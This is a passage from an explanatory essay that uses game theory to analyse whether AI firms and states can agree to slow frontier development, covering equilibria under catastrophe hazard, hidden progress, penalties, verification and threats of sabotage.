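Suppose first that two firms are tied at the threshold, that each must choose one speed and keep it forever, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant h. Pacing together is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4 years of current profit, and racing together is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + h) years. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

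| Hazard per year | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Game with one permanent choice | Equilibria when firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.26 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 2.94 | 1.26 | 1.23 | Deadlock | Only racing |
| 9% | 4.17 | 4.00 | 3.45 | 2.56 | 0.17 | 0.88 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 3.70 | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.38 | −0.30 | 0.74 | Stag hunt | Only pacing |

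The last column gives Fudenberg and Koh's main result for equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current positions. Permanent pacing from the threshold is impossible if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that both firms give up by pacing together (here 5 per cent a year). Racing stops being an equilibrium if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the growth that one firm gives up by slowing alone (here 10 per cent). Between these values, pacing and racing are both equilibria. If the hazard rises with distance from safety, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

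### Why pacing is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy

At a hazard of 9 per cent, a firm would gain 0.17 by racing if its rival paced forever. But the firm is deterred because it expects its rival to respond by racing, and a mutual race is worth 3.45, less than the 4 from mutual pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is exactly at the threshold and one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If the leader keeps racing, its future profits are worth 3.45 years of current profit. If it slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up in two years. Slowing is worth 3.70 if both firms then pace, but 3.40 if the rival keeps racing. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it thinks the rival will do after catching up.

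Above 10 per cent, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that always raced. The leader sets the level of danger, so slowing to the threshold makes both firms safe, and that safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up. So two firms cannot both plan to race in every situation.

Pacing is still not dominant, however high the hazard. If two firms are level and one will race whatever happens, that firm alone determines the danger. The other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down and only loses profits, which is why fear is positive in every row of the table. Pacing prevails in the top region because a rival that raced whatever happened would be acting against its own interests. A firm that expects such a rival anyway should race.

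Faster safety progress favours pacing. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the limits would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2.5 and 5 per cent, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Faster safety progress also weakens the case for pacing by making a race less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first. If the hazard rises in proportion to distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. Patience favours pacing when the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to later danger. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change the limits.

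Whether an agreement is feasible also depends on the starting position, so one that is feasible now may not be after another few years of racing. At a constant hazard of 9 per cent, two firms that are tied and above the threshold would stop to let safety catch up only if it could do so within about 15 months. If it would take longer, both would keep racing, even under the pacing strategy.

Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster. A firm that also cared about the public would be easier to persuade to pace its development. But cooperation can be profitable without being safe, because for some combinations of hazard and patience, the firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. The model also has only two firms, whereas a real agreement would have to cover every company able to reach the frontier.

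### Hidden progress

Firms usually develop and test models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag during which new capabilities are invisible to a rival and create neither profit nor risk. A firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond and keeps it through the race that follows.

With a constant hazard of 6 per cent, pacing survives a lag of up to about ten months, and at 9 per cent, up to about six years. Above 10 per cent it survives any lag, because racing against a firm that keeps pacing is no longer profitable. These limits depend on the slow growth rates in the example. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the ten-month limit would fall to about one month.

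Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing internal progress, and suggest embedded evaluators as one way to do so. An evaluator helps only if rivals learn what it finds. Evaluators also need access, and thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. Under Musk's alternative, companies would keep researching but withhold the results from the public, which would make violations harder to see.

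### How large a penalty has to be

Making compliance dominant takes a consequence that does not depend on the other party's good behaviour. Suppose inspectors detect a violation with probability d, and the violator then pays a penalty F. On average, T and P both fall by dF, so compliance is dominant when

d × F > greed and d × F > fear.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, greed (the gain from defecting when the other side cooperates) is 2, and fear (the gain from defecting when the other side defects) is 1. If defection has a 40 per cent chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed 2/0.4 = 5 to make cooperation the dominant strategy. A penalty between 2.5 and 5 leaves a game of chicken, in which each side does best to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects.

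The penalty must apply to a violator even if the other party has also cheated. Many agreements lapse once someone breaks them, so only a lone violator is penalized. A penalty of 6 would then reduce greed to −0.4 but leave fear at 1, and each party would comply only if it trusted the other to do so. The threat to resume racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same weakness, because it doesn't penalize a firm that is already in a race.

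False accusations also raise the required penalty. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant party 10 per cent of the time, cheating raises the chance of being penalised by only 30 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 6.67 to deter it. Each compliant party would then expect to lose about 0.67 to mistaken penalties.

Delay in detection lets the gains from cheating accumulate. Suppose a violator gains 2 at the start of each year and inspectors have a single 40 per cent chance to catch it after three years. The total gain is 6, so the penalty must exceed 15 to deter cheating. If the violator discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, this threshold rises to 18.2, because the gains come before the penalty.

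The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, shows how detection of violations might be delayed. It would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would examine their records and report to the government every six months (Policy Gradients). If each review had a 40 per cent chance of finding a violation, a violation that began just after a review would go undetected for 15 months on average. Developers would also choose their own verifiers, which gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient.

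The most serious problem arises if the violator can win before anyone acts. Let w be the chance that a detected violator has already gained enough power to escape punishment. The expected penalty is then d(1 − w)F. In the example, the penalty F must exceed 10 if w is one-half and 50 if w is 0.9. If w is 1, no penalty is large enough. Members of the ozone treaty could restrict trade with a violator years after the offence, but a state with a decisive military advantage might be able to ignore its rivals' sanctions.

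Companies could deposit money before the race, so that nobody would have to collect a penalty from the winner. But a deposit large enough to outweigh control of superintelligence may be more than any company owns, and states would hesitate to let another party hold anything so valuable. Early detection is therefore more useful than a heavier penalty in a race that could end suddenly.

### Reducing the cost of being deceived

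The political scientist Robert Jervis studied a related problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), in which the measures one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate if being exploited would harm them less, because they can then accept the risk. In the terms used here, raising S reduces fear.

He gave particular weight to military technology. If defence is easier than attack, a state that wrongly trusted a rival can still protect itself. If defensive weapons also look different from offensive ones, states can arm for protection without alarming others, and preparations to attack serve as a warning. AI is difficult in both respects, because the same model can defend a computer network or attack one, and an observer may be unable to tell a safety project from an attempt to move ahead.

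Reducing a firm's loss from being deceived can matter more than reducing its temptation to cheat. In the pacing example with a 9 per cent hazard, greed is 0.17 and fear is 0.88. With 40 per cent detection, a penalty would have to exceed 2.2 years of current profit to make pacing dominant, almost entirely because of fear. If a deceived firm could halve its loss, a penalty of just over 1.1 years of profit would be enough.

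A firm could limit its loss from a rival's violation by keeping its staff and computers ready to resume work quickly. States could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Slowing down in small steps also limits the loss. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, puts little of its position at risk if nobody follows, but such a short wait limits how much safety research the company can do.

A lead similarly protects the party that holds it. Amodei supports restrictions on advanced chip sales to China and stronger measures against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would reduce what the United States could lose if China cheated, but they would also increase what China could lose if the United States cheated, making China less willing to agree.

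### Checking compliance

Roussel and colleagues write that the lack of ways to verify an agreement is a practical obstacle even when a moratorium would benefit both states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance without giving away secrets. Large-scale AI development depends on many specialised chips, which are easier to count and monitor than software. But knowing that a state has chips reveals little about how it uses them, so inspectors also need evidence of what the chips are computing.

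*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and ways for staff to report violations. Much of the technology does not exist yet or still needs testing against determined cheating.

Independent layers of detection can be effective together even if each is weak. If each of six layers had a 15 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it 62 per cent of the time, and the penalty needed in the standard example would fall from 13.3 to 3.2. The improvement would be smaller if one trick could defeat several layers at once. Better algorithms could also let a violator do more with fewer chips, which would gradually weaken any system based on counting chips.

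Governments need to prepare these methods in advance. A report by IFP, an American policy research organisation, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. The dialogue would then produce guidelines and measures that a later agreement could use, even if neither government is yet ready to limit its own companies.

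### Threatening to sabotage a rival

With no court to enforce restraint, states may try to enforce it themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage its project. Rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would discourage every state from trying.

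Successful sabotage reduces greed by depriving the racing state of its prize, and reduces fear by protecting the state that held back. The threat of sabotage could make restraint dominant, but only if it is credible and likely to work. In the standard example, suppose a successful attack restores the attacker's payoff to 3, while a failed one starts a war that leaves it with −5. Attacking is better than accepting defeat, which gives 0, if the chance of success exceeds 62.5 per cent. The state would still prefer to join the race, which gives it 1, unless that chance exceeds 75 per cent.

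Fear of defeat can make a state willing to attack without making it willing to hold back from the race. If defeat were worth −100, even an attack likely to fail would be better than accepting defeat, so the threat to attack would be much more credible. But the 75 per cent requirement would not change, because joining the race would still give the state 1.

Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that AI sabotage would deter as reliably as nuclear retaliation does. A government may not know how close its rival is to a breakthrough or whether an attack would stop it, and a mistaken strike could start a war. An uncertain threat can still deter a cautious rival, as supporters can point out, but the uncertainty also encourages a bolder rival to bet that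 nobody will strike in time.

Sabotage also conflicts with other safeguards. Companies need strong security to stop thieves and hostile governments from stealing their models, but that security also makes sabotage harder. Hiding or dispersing data centres would protect them from attack but make them harder to inspect.

### Promising to slow down if others do

Companies and governments that do not want to slow AI development alone can promise to slow down if others do. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined. His answer would show whether he objects to pausing itself or only to pausing alone.

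A statement of this kind may build trust in a stag hunt, but it doesn't change the payoffs, so defection remains dominant in a prisoner's dilemma. The wording also matters, because if each company promises to slow down once its rival has, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down.

Suppose two players can each sign a binding contract that requires both to cooperate if both sign, and has no effect otherwise. In the standard example, they get 3 each if both sign. If either refuses, both defect and get 1 each.

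| | The other signs | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player signs | 3 | 1 |
| Player refuses | 1 | 1 |

Signing is only weakly dominant, so mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, as with treaties that require a minimum number of members. A small bonus for a party that signs alone would make signing strictly dominant, as in the crowdfunding example.

This result concerns the decision to sign. Once both have signed, each can still gain 2 by secretly breaking the contract, so the same conditions on detection and penalties apply. Competition law may also require competing companies to get the government's permission to sign. Without enforcement, a conditional promise can at best support the kind of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe.
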